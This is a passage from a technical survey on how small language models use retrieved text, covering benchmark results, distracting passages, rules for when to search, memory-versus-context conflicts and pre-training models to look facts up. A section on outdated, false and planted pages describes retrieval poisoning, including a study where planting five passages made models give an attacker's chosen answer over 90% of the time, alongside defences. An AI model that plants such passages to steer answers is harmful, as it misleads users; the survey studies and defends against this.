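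Some of those right answers must have come from memory. A related study, *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025), measured Qwen2.5 7B's closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions as 44.2%, using another language model to judge whether the meaning was right. Even if the model had kept all of these answers, it would have needed to answer about two thirds of the remaining questions from the passage to reach 82.4%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different samples and scoring, but it is far above 14.6%.

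The more lenient scoring can't explain the whole difference. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, scored by exact match, as Pandey did, but retrieved three passages per question from the whole of Wikipedia. These are their results for models without any extra training:

| Questions | 3B closed-book | 3B with retrieval | 7B closed-book | 7B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.6% | 34.8% | 13.4% | 34.9% |
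| TriviaQA | 28.8% | 54.4% | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| PopQA | 10.8% | 38.7% | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| HotpotQA | 14.9% | 25.5% | 18.3% | 29.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 24.4% | 22.6% | 25.0% | 23.5% |

Retrieval helped on both collections that Pandey used. It slightly hurt results only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where each question needs several facts and a single search may not find them all.

None of these studies repeats Pandey's procedure exactly, but the age of the models can't explain Pandey's results, since Qwen2.5 did well elsewhere. Size is also an unlikely explanation, because the 3B and 70B models did about equally well with annotated passages. Pandey estimated from the upward trend that a model might need more than 7 billion parameters to answer half of the unknown questions with an oracle passage, but these studies don't support that estimate.

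Compression may have contributed, because Pandey ran the Qwen and SmolLM2 models at 4 bits per weight, which can damage a model. Llama 3.1 8B ran at 16 bits and also did worse with retrieval, so compression is not the only cause of that loss. But Pandey never gave Llama oracle passages, so the effect of compression on reading is untested.

### Passages that contain the answer without supporting it

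A more likely explanation is that many oracle passages didn't answer the question. A passage can include "Denmark" or "1889" and be about something else. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard in *Sufficient Context*, calling a context sufficient if it gives enough information to work out a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated page that gives Silva's old club counts as sufficient.

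Joren and colleagues labelled 115 examples by hand and found that 13% of the contexts containing the reference answer were insufficient. The share was probably higher among Pandey's passages, since a single 100-word passage will often lack one of the facts that a HotpotQA question needs. When a fact is missing, a refusal is the right response, and an answer that doesn't overlap with the passage may be an attempt to use memory. However, leaving out the 15% of oracle passages with the lowest scores changed accuracy by at most one point, which counts against this explanation.

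### What exact match measures

Exact-match scoring also made the results look worse. When Pandey accepted correct answers inside longer sentences, the 7B model's score on unknown questions with oracle passages rose from 14.6% to about 21%. A question counts as known only if the closed-book answer matched the reference exactly, so retrieval can't improve the score on known questions, and any change of wording counts as a loss. For example, if a model answers "1889" from memory and "According to the context, 1889" with a passage, the second answer is marked wrong even though it is correct.

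When Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B to reason step by step, still without documents, its score on Natural Questions fell from 13.4% to 4.8%. The prompt did not change what the model had memorised, so the format of its output is a plausible cause of the drop.

Models with about a billion parameters have even more trouble with formats. In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) gave several of them questions with context. Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, scored 68.3% on PopQA but zero on Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 51.4%. Three models, including Phi-1.5, scored zero on FEVER, a fact-checking test, because they repeated the context or the answer options instead of answering as instructed.

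Pandey's zero for the 360M model may depend on the task. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a 355M version of GPT-2, a much older model, as a baseline for models trained from the start to look facts up. The task was to complete sentences such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ...", and an answer counted if the right word was among the first five. With four Wikipedia articles in its input, the model's score rose from 28.4% to 75.8%. This task is easier than Pandey's because the articles often contain nearly the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues also observed that small models often struggle to use retrieved text and that irrelevant information can distract them.

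### Results for newer models

Studies of Qwen3 suggest that small models use the passages they are given better than Pandey found, but still far from reliably. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with up to 264 million web documents. On Natural Questions, retrieval from the first 22 million documents corrected between 16.2% and 20.6% of the answers that each model got wrong without retrieval.

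They divided this figure by the share of questions whose answers appeared in the eight passages given to the model, which gives a rough estimate of $r$ for unknown questions. This estimate peaked near 42% for the 1.7B and 4B models and was lower for the 14B model. It hardly changed as the collection grew, so accuracy rose mainly because the retriever found more answers. With three times as many documents, the 1.7B model overtook a 4B model that had only the original 22 million, but the 4B model also improved with the larger collection.

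Exact-match scoring and passages that contain the answer by chance still affect the 42% estimate, and they affect results for larger models too. In *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Qwen3-14B scored 39.0% by exact match on Natural Questions with ordinary retrieval, only about four points more than the much smaller models that Jin and colleagues tested.

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of the problems with wording. In *Pocket RAG* (2026), Qwen3 0.6B correctly answered 89% of 200 questions on psychological first aid without documents and 94% with them. A model of this size can therefore use retrieved text when it only has to choose an option, although its high score without documents left little room for improvement on this test.

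Results can still vary widely between models of similar size. *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests a different task, rating the severity of system log entries. With retrieval, Qwen3-4B reached 95.6% accuracy and Qwen3-0.6B reached 88.1%. Qwen3-1.7B, however, fell to 29.0% with retrieval, from 43.3% with only a few fixed examples. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning got nothing right and took over three minutes per entry.

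The evidence as a whole supports a milder conclusion than Pandey's. Small models can read a passage that clearly answers the question, and with a good retriever they usually gain more than they lose. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this, scoring answers by meaning. Averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 44% closed-book and 68.5% with five retrieved passages, close to the 72% or so that Llama 3.3 70B scored closed-book.

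### Distracting passages

Reading becomes harder when a retriever also returns passages that look relevant but lack the answer. Amiraz and colleagues measured how distracting such a passage is by telling a model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. For a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $d$, the distracting effect is

$$\text{DE}_q(d) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, d)$$

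A value near 1 means the model almost always tries to answer from the passage. Amiraz and colleagues called passages scoring above 0.8 hard distractors and those scoring below 0.2 weak distractors, then added either a hard or a weak one to the annotated passage.

| Model | Annotated passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
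| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% |

A hard distractor lowered the 3B models' scores by about 11 points and the 70B model's by about 6. Model size therefore seems to matter more for ignoring a bad passage than for reading a good one.

One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The annotated passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned a belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but explicitly labelled it incorrect. Falcon-3-3B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

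Better retrievers find more answers, but the irrelevant passages they rank highly are also more distracting, because a passage that misleads a good retriever tends to mislead the language model too. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, the top ten results from dense retrievers included at least one hard distractor for over 60% of questions.

### Position in the input

A language model may give more weight to text at the beginning or end of its input than to text in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". To measure this, Cuconasu and colleagues placed one relevant passage among four weak distractors and tested it in each of the five positions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last, closest to the question. Replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered the score by about 6 points in the middle position and 7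 in the last, so a position that helps the model use a relevant passage can also make a distractor more harmful.

The effects of passage order mostly cancel out with real search results, since relevant and distracting passages both tend to rank near the top. Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.5% with five passages in order of rank, 71.3% in reverse order and 71.0% in random order. Neither ranked nor reverse order differed statistically significantly from random order, for this model or for the other three with five passages. Reordering a handful of passages is therefore unlikely to help a small model much.

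### Insufficient evidence and refusal

A model should usually decline to answer when the passages don't contain the answer, but adding passages can make it more willing to answer. Joren and colleagues found this in two large models. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 84.1% to 52%. The weaker models in the study, including Gemma 2 27B, often gave wrong answers or declined even when the passages contained enough information to answer.

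Refusals also vary within a model family. In Pandey's tests with oracle passages, they made up 20% of the 1.5B model's errors, 7% of the 3B model's and 24% of the 7B model's. Pandey suspects that differences in instruction tuning, rather than size, caused this pattern.

Leading models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, sometimes from memory and sometimes by combining memory with a partial clue, so withholding every such answer would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from whether the context was sufficient and how confident the language model was. Declining the riskiest questions raised the proportion of correct answers by 2 to 10% among the questions still answered. The model that judged sufficiency had 24 billion parameters, so this version of the method would not suit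 someone who can run only a small model.

### Reranking and shorter inputs

Reranking helps most when the first search is weak. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3% with BM25, but only from 68.0% to 68.5% with a strong dense retriever. In *Pocket RAG*, it raised Qwen3 0.6B from 94% to 97%. A reranker also moves the most convincing distractors towards the top, so the model still needs to be able to recognise them.

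Limiting the number of passages matters more for very small models. Subramanian and colleagues built B1ade-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model trained for RAG. Its average answer-quality score fell from 0.654 to 0.466 when they gave it ten passages instead of five. The same change made little difference to the larger models that Cuconasu and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5 7B went from 68.5% to 70.2%, and Llama 3.2 3B from 65.8% to 64.5%. Developers should therefore choose the number of passages by testing the particular model.

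A program can select and organise the relevant parts of a long document before the model answers. With the method in *Realize What Matters* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.2% on Loong, a test of questions about long documents. Two competing methods scored lower with a 35-billion-parameter model from the same family, but Qwen3.5-4B still got most questions wrong.

### Training models to read

Showing a model a few worked examples in the prompt helps only a little. In *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examples raised Qwen3-14B's average score on five question sets from 40.7% to 42.0%. Training an adapter, a small added component, raised the score to 45.7% without examples.

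Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, each with five passages. Half of the training examples had one relevant passage and four hard distractors, and the other half had only distractors. The test questions came with a mixture of ordinary search results and hard distractors.

| Model | Natural Questions, before → after | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
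| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.9% → 42.8% | 35.9% → 43.2% | 67.8% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% → 49.4% | 39.3% → 50.4% | 73.5% → 82.0% |

Much of the improvement came from ignoring bad passages. On Natural Questions, training raised the 8B model's accuracy from 56.7% to 59.8% when a relevant passage was present ($r$), and from 12.8% to 32.0% when none was ($m$). About 63% of the test questions had a relevant passage, so by the formula at the start of this section, the increase in $m$ accounts for roughly four fifths of the total gain. Fine-tuning on ordinary search results gave the model a higher $r$, 62.4%, but a lower $m$ and a lower overall score.

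Training a model to decline at the right time is harder. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 3, an open model, on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. It declined more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

Some developers build small models specifically for RAG. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on a large synthetic collection of retrieval tasks. The models learn to rewrite queries, rank sources and support their statements with direct quotations. Langlais and colleagues report that both models outperform others below 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and are competitive with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. If so, specialised training can make up for a large difference in size on this kind of question.

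Such training can also make a model's answers less correct, as it did with B1ade-1B. Subramanian and colleagues rewarded the model only for answers that resembled the reference, but it learned to cite its passages in 42.4% of responses. It scored 0.681 for faithfulness to the passages, up from 0.639 for the Llama model it was built from, but its correctness fell from 0.636 to 0.541. Only 38.8% of its direct quotations were accurate. A harness can catch misquotations with little compute by searching the retrieved passages for each quotation before it shows the answer.

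## Choosing between memory and the retrieved text

A small model that can look things up needs a rule for whether to search and another for what to answer when the retrieved text contradicts its memory. A bad choice in either case can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Rules for when to search

The simplest rule is to search for every question. The model then doesn't have to decide when to search, but some searches will be unnecessary, and poor passages will sometimes lead it to replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one.

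In 2023, Mallen and colleagues suggested retrieving only for rare subjects, since models recall popular ones fairly well without help. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) describes ways to make this decision without running the language model. A classifier uses the Wikipedia page views of the people and things in the question, the number of facts a knowledge graph lists about them, and the type of question, such as a comparison or a count.

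Other rules trigger a search when the model is uncertain. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy of each token in the model's answer:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} P_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \log_2 P_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum covers every token $w$ that could come next, given the question $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<t}$. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The system searches when the average or the highest entropy in the answer exceeds a threshold. FLARE, published in 2023 by Jiang and colleagues, drafts the next sentence and uses the draft as a search query if any token's probability is too low. Other methods generate several answers and search if they differ, or train a small probe on the model's internal activations. The probes in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval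 and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) distinguish missing knowledge, which triggers a search, from competing answers, which trigger longer reasoning.

A system can also learn when to search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Self-RAG, in which Asai and colleagues (2023) trained a model to output a special token when it needs a search and other tokens that grade its own output. Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier that chooses between no search, one search and several.

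All these rules try to estimate whether a search is worth its cost. Suppose a right answer is worth $V$, a wrong one does harm $W$, and a lookup costs $c$ in the same units. If the model has a chance $p_M$ of being right from memory and $p_L$ after a lookup, searching is worthwhile when

$$p_L - p_M > \frac{c}{V + W}$$

If $V$ and $W$ are both 1 and a lookup carries a penalty of 0.05, the lookup is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 2.5 percentage points. Declining to answer has a value of 0, so the model should decline when its best chance of being right is below $W/(V+W)$, which is 50% here.

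In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using BM25 to search a copy of Wikipedia. The table compares the two fixed rules with the best of 27 uncertainty measures on each set of 500 questions. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

| Questions | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty rule | Searches per question with that rule |
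|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

The uncertainty rule was clearly useful only on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most questions from memory. It avoided 72% of the searches there and scored 5.2 points higher than searching every time. On the other sets, it searched for almost every question and gained less than two points. Those gains could be chance, especially as the table shows whichever measure did best on each set. The rule also adds computation, because the model has to attempt an answer from memory before the system can measure its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the model ran twice for nearly every question, and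 the rule avoided only 1% of searches.

More elaborate methods were not much better at detecting what the model knew. DRAGIN, which also monitors token probabilities, scored 66.6% on TriviaQA but averaged about four model calls and two searches per question. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that its decisions about when to search poorly matched the model's knowledge, so its good scores probably come from searching repeatedly.

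### How well small models judge their own knowledge

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the AA-Omniscience test to measure whether models decline to answer questions beyond their knowledge. It penalises wrong answers but not refusals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), Qwen3.5 4B answered 12.8% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 80%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals, so the model got about 70% of all the questions wrong. Qwen3.5 9B, slightly above the small range, also got about 70% wrong.

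Some large models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although this version of the test has different questions.

These rates measure a model's behaviour, which may not match its internal signals. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that leaderboards that count only right answers encourage developers to build models that guess. A model trained this way might answer even when its entropy is high, so a harness that reads the entropy could make better decisions than the model.

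*Evolve* avoids relying on the model's self-assessment. Its developer, Dikran Hovagimian, gave 250 MMLU questions to Qwen3.5 2B, which answered 70.4% correctly and 28% wrongly without hedging or refusing. It therefore expressed doubt about almost none of the questions it missed. But MMLU is multiple-choice, which gives a model little opportunity to express doubt, so the problem may be smaller with open questions.

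In Evolve, the 2B model only sorts questions into factual, coding and conversational ones and writes search texts for the factual ones. The system looks up every factual question in a store of short encyclopedic articles. If no stored article is similar enough to the search text, a much larger "teacher" model writes a new one, and the system keeps it for later questions. The system therefore uses a similarity score, rather than the small model's confidence, to decide when it needs new text.

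When the 2B model had to answer only from these articles, its score rose from 33.0% to 84.0% on a set of mostly obscure questions and from 30.4% to 82.4% on TriviaQA. On MMLU, where the model already knew much of the material, its score fell by 3.6 points to 66.8%, and its average response time rose from 2 to 13 seconds. Allowing the model to add its own knowledge recovered less than half of the lost points. On these figures, always looking things up is worthwhile for obscure facts but not for familiar material.

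Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, tested whether a small search agent could safely skip searches when it was most confident of the answer. Without extra training, small models searched less often than large ones, despite knowing less. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to search for every fact it needed, then made it answer the queries it was most confident about from memory. The table shows how many points its HotpotQA score fell under two versions of the training.

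| Queries answered from memory | Qwen3-1.7B, trained to search | Qwen3-32B, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 1% | 0.8 to 1.9 | less than 0.1 |
| Most confident 5% | 4.8 to 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Most confident 10% | 14.5 to 15.0 | 0.6 |
| Most confident 20% | 18.0 to 22.0 | 5.2 |

Skipping 5% of the searches can do this much damage because the trained models made two to three searches per question. Up to about 14% of the questions could therefore be affected, and one wrong fact often ruins an answer. The confidence estimates were well calibrated, so the main problem was that the small model could recall very few facts with high confidence. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of size, since only the small model had been trained never to answer from memory. Forced lookup also helps Co-LMLM, which learned to fetch facts during pre-training.

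Rules based on rarity or uncertainty can miss facts that have changed. Bernardo Silva is a popular subject, and a model may name Manchester City as his club with low entropy. Both rules would then skip the search, even though his club can change. A system can add a separate check for questions whose answers change over time, such as the classifier in TA-ARE, a method mentioned in *Evolve*.

Developers can also train models to decline more often, but many methods reduce accuracy. *KARL*, which is unrelated to the Databricks system of the same name, compares several reward schemes for training. Rewarding only right answers removed refusals completely. Rewarding refusals as well lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 16.8% for a Llama 3.1 model and 18.0% for a Qwen2.5 model, and in some training runs the model learned to decline everything. The KARL method raised accuracy about as much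 as rewarding only right answers did, but kept many more refusals. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that models whose factual recall was suppressed during pre-training were right more often when they chose to answer, and attempted about as many answerable questions.

### Conflicts between memory and a passage

To study conflicts, researchers choose a fact that a model probably knows, change it in a piece of text and ask about it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The answer "Warsaw" indicates that the model used its memory, while "London" indicates that it followed the text. They also tested fluent passages of about 120 tokens that elaborated on each false claim. The table shows how often models in the Qwen3 family gave the false answer to 2,146 questions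 about capitals, official languages, athletes, authors and companies.

| Model | One false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76% | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 94% |

The larger models were misled less often by a bare false sentence, but a fluent passage misled models of every size. Part of the difference in the first column is due to knowledge, since a model that never stored a fact can't use it to reject a false claim. With no false claim in the prompt, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B answered only 28% of such questions correctly, compared with 64% for the 14B version.

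Differences in fluency also explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept to their memory in 47% of cases after a simple swap of names. In a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

Small changes in the question can matter more than the size of the model. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of ...", Qwen3-14B went from never answering from memory to doing so 95% of the time. They gave the models raw text without the usual chat format, so an assistant in ordinary use may respond differently. Even so, a result from a single prompt doesn't establish how much a model relies on its sources in general.

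The smallest models also had trouble with the word "not". Pythia 160M preferred London 96% of the time when the text stated that London was the capital of Poland, and 97% of the time when it stated that London was *not* the capital. For Pythia 12B, adding "not" reduced the figure from 51% to 9%. Very small models may therefore be misled by corrections and fact-checks, which repeat a false claim to deny it.

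In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified the answer a model consistently gave, then showed it a passage that contradicted that answer, either plausibly or implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage gave the pull of Mars's gravity as the cause and the implausible one gave a dance party. Even when Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a supporting passage to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The questions had four options, so the last figure is not far above the 25% expected by chance. Open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters also did worse when a passage contradicted their memory.

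Instructions therefore only partly control this choice. The reverse instruction, to use only the passage, didn't fully work either, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with supporting ones. Pandey had also found that telling a 3B model it could ignore unhelpful passages barely changed its score.

Larger models can be easier to mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested models with misleading worked examples instead of passages, and larger Qwen3 base models resisted these less. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the leading models tested, but still gave the misleading answer 40% of the time.

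### Accepting corrections without accepting errors

A model that always follows its sources will accept every correction and every error in them. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how often the large models of the time accepted each. The first two columns of figures below come from cases where either the model's memory or the passage was right, but not both.

| Model | Kept a right memory | Accepted a right passage | Break-even reliability |
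|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 90.1% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 88.1% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 90.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 86.0% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 84.1% | 60% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. Let $a$ be the chance that the model keeps a right memory, $b$ the chance that it accepts a right passage, and $s$ the share of these conflicts in which the passage is right. The model's own judgement then gives a right answer in $bs + a(1-s)$ of cases, while always following the passage gives one in $s$ of cases. Always following is better when

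$$s > \frac{a}{a + 1 - b}$$

Following every passage would have been better for GPT-3.5 if passages were right in more than 60% of conflicts, and for Claude Opus if they were right in more than 86%. The models differed far more in how often they kept a right memory than in how often they accepted a right passage, so a model can get better at resisting errors without ignoring corrections.

*ClashEval* did not test the small models discussed here, but the formula applies to them too. For facts that changed after training, a small model's memory is usually wrong and $s$ is close to 1 for any decent source, so following the passage is the better policy. Following it is riskiest when the model has stored the fact correctly and anyone can edit the source.

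### Outdated, false and planted pages

An outdated page is often the most convincing wrong source, because it is genuine and was once correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Among questions that a model answered correctly without documents, one outdated document reversed 30% of the answers for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the model was instructed to follow the document.

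Neither size nor knowledge gave models much protection against outdated documents. The researchers found no systematic difference between smaller and larger versions of the open models, and a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5. The open models followed up-to-date documents 97 to 100% of the time, but they also followed many outdated ones.

In the *HoH* (2025) tests, search engines returned outdated documents for more than half of the questions. These documents lowered accuracy far more than passages that were merely distracting.

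Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested false passages on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. He replaced the right answer in a genuine passage with a name, year or number of the same kind. In a passage about who sang a song, for example, he changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. He placed the altered passage among four others that didn't contain the answer. The models had clear instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient.

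The models followed these instructions well when the evidence was missing, answering at most 3% of those questions. With one false passage, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first made little difference. A well-written false passage counts as sufficient evidence, so the instructions don't rule out using it.

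Attackers can add such passages on purpose. Setiawan cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which planting five passages per question made the model give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. Anyone who can add pages to a datastore, or get them into search results, can influence the model's answers.

Machine-written text can help or harm, depending on whether it is accurate. A language model writes all of Evolve's articles, and they greatly improved the small model's answers. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages that lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy. Fluent writing used to be weak evidence that an author had taken care, because it took some effort, but a language model can now produce a fluent false page with almost no effort. If Evolve's teacher makes a mistake in an article, the system may reuse that article for every similar question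 until it expires.

### Defences

One defence is to require agreement between several independent sources. If each source is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two out of three are right 89.6% of the time. If two of them copied the third, the figure stays at 80%. Models are bad at telling independent sources from copies using the text alone. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a false sentence once, every Pythia model preferred the false answer at least 85% of the time. A small model can still help by reading each page separately and extracting its answer, while the harness removes near-identical pages and counts the answers from the rest. This takes one model call per page, and disagreement is common. A 2025 study cited by Setiawan found conflicting information in about a quarter of the sets of passages retrieved from the web.

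Dates help more when the harness interprets them. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same 50 old documents with a current date either before or after the advice stopped applying. The date alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, but the smaller models improved much less. It is therefore safer to remove expired documents before a small model reads them. Evolve similarly has the teacher set an expiry time for each article, from minutes for live prices to a year for stable facts. When someone needs an expired article, the system requests a new version, which can be only as current as the teacher's information.

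The harness can also rank sources by reliability and age, without relying on the small model's judgement. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a reranker that combined relevance, date and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one reduced the harm from outdated pages by 4.6 to 10.0 points. This reranker works only if the dates are correct. For a narrow subject, a fixed list of trusted sites, like the one in k33g's set-up, is simpler and also keeps out most planted pages.

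The harness can also check the model's quotations against the retrieved passages. This catches invented quotations, but an answer copied accurately from a page that is wrong will still pass.

The only defence that relies on the small model's own knowledge is to compare its answer from the passages with its closed-book answer and abstain if they differ. With this check, the models in Setiawan's tests answered 13.3% of the false-passage questions, down from 41.6%, but they also discarded many correct answers. A second version used a separate classifier to check whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer. It kept more of the correct answers, but failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

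Both versions accept the passage if the model has no confident closed-book answer, so they offer no protection against incorrect passages about the rare facts that small models most need to look up. They can also reject a correct passage when a fact has changed. For example, a model whose confident closed-book answer is that Bernardo Silva plays for Manchester City would abstain when given a passage that correctly lists him as a Real Madrid player.

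## Training a model from the start to look facts up

Most developers add retrieval to a finished model, whose weights already hold the facts that its training text repeated often enough. Those facts can conflict with what the model retrieves. Three research projects from 2025 and 2026 instead rewrite the training text so that the model learns throughout pre-training to look facts up and gains little from memorising them. Their results are the most direct evidence so far on the separation claim, that developers can remove factual knowledge from a model's weights without harming its reasoning.

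### Leaving the answer out of the loss

The preparation is similar in all three projects. A language model marks the places in the training text where a specific fact, such as a date or a name, comes next. The developers insert a lookup before each fact, made up of a query and the text it returns. They then train a new model to predict the next token as usual, but exclude the returned text from the loss.

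The earliest of the three systems is LMLM, short for limited memory language model, which a group at Cornell University first described in 2025. In the version published since, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

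Here $m_t$ is 0 if the token $x_t$ is part of the returned text or is the marker that closes it, and 1 otherwise. If $m_t$ were always 1, this would be the ordinary loss. The table shows what happens during training to the paper's example sentence, "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769".

| Part of the rewritten sentence | Counts towards the loss? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Learns ordinary language |
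| A marker that opens a lookup | Yes | Learns when to look something up |
| The query: "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Yes | Learns what to ask for |
| The returned text: "August 15, 1769" | No | None from predicting it |
| The original text: "August 15, 1769" | Yes | Learns to copy the returned text |

The date appears twice, but only the second copy counts towards the training loss. The model can predict that copy easily because the first comes just before it. With nothing to copy and no information about Napoleon, a model would have to spread its probability over tens of thousands of dates. If there were 67,200 equally likely dates, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, its loss on the date would be about 16 bits, and it could lower that only by storing the date. A model that copies with 99% reliability has a loss of about 0.01 bits, so storing the date would barely lower its loss. If the first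 copy counted too, the model would have to predict it with nothing to copy, and memorising the date would lower the loss much more.

Zhao and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning models on facts about fictional authors. Models trained with the ordinary loss soon learned to predict the returned values, while those trained with the masked loss remained bad at it throughout training.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues separate common knowledge from specific knowledge. Common knowledge, such as the fact that people have a mother and were born at some place and time, belongs in the weights because it helps with any biography. The model can look up specific knowledge, such as the name of Napoleon's mother, which is useful for very little else.

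### LMLM and its triples

LMLM's store holds facts as triples of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). GPT-4o annotated a small sample of passages with lookups, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then annotated a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens, which yielded 54.6 million triples. Because GPT-4o had access to the whole passage, some of its lookups were for facts that nothing earlier in the passage suggested. A filter removed the 10% of its lookups that were hardest to predict from the preceding text.

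When the trained model writes a query, a program turns it into a vector and compares that vector with the stored triples. The program returns the value of the closest match, or the word "unknown" if no match is close enough. The harness can therefore detect a failed lookup, unlike a failure of memory.

Zhao and colleagues compared each LMLM with a model of the same design trained on the same text without lookups. FActScore is the share of claims in model-written biographies that a checker can confirm from a trusted source. In T-REx, the model completes factual sentences, and the PopQA questions used here are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages are rarely viewed.

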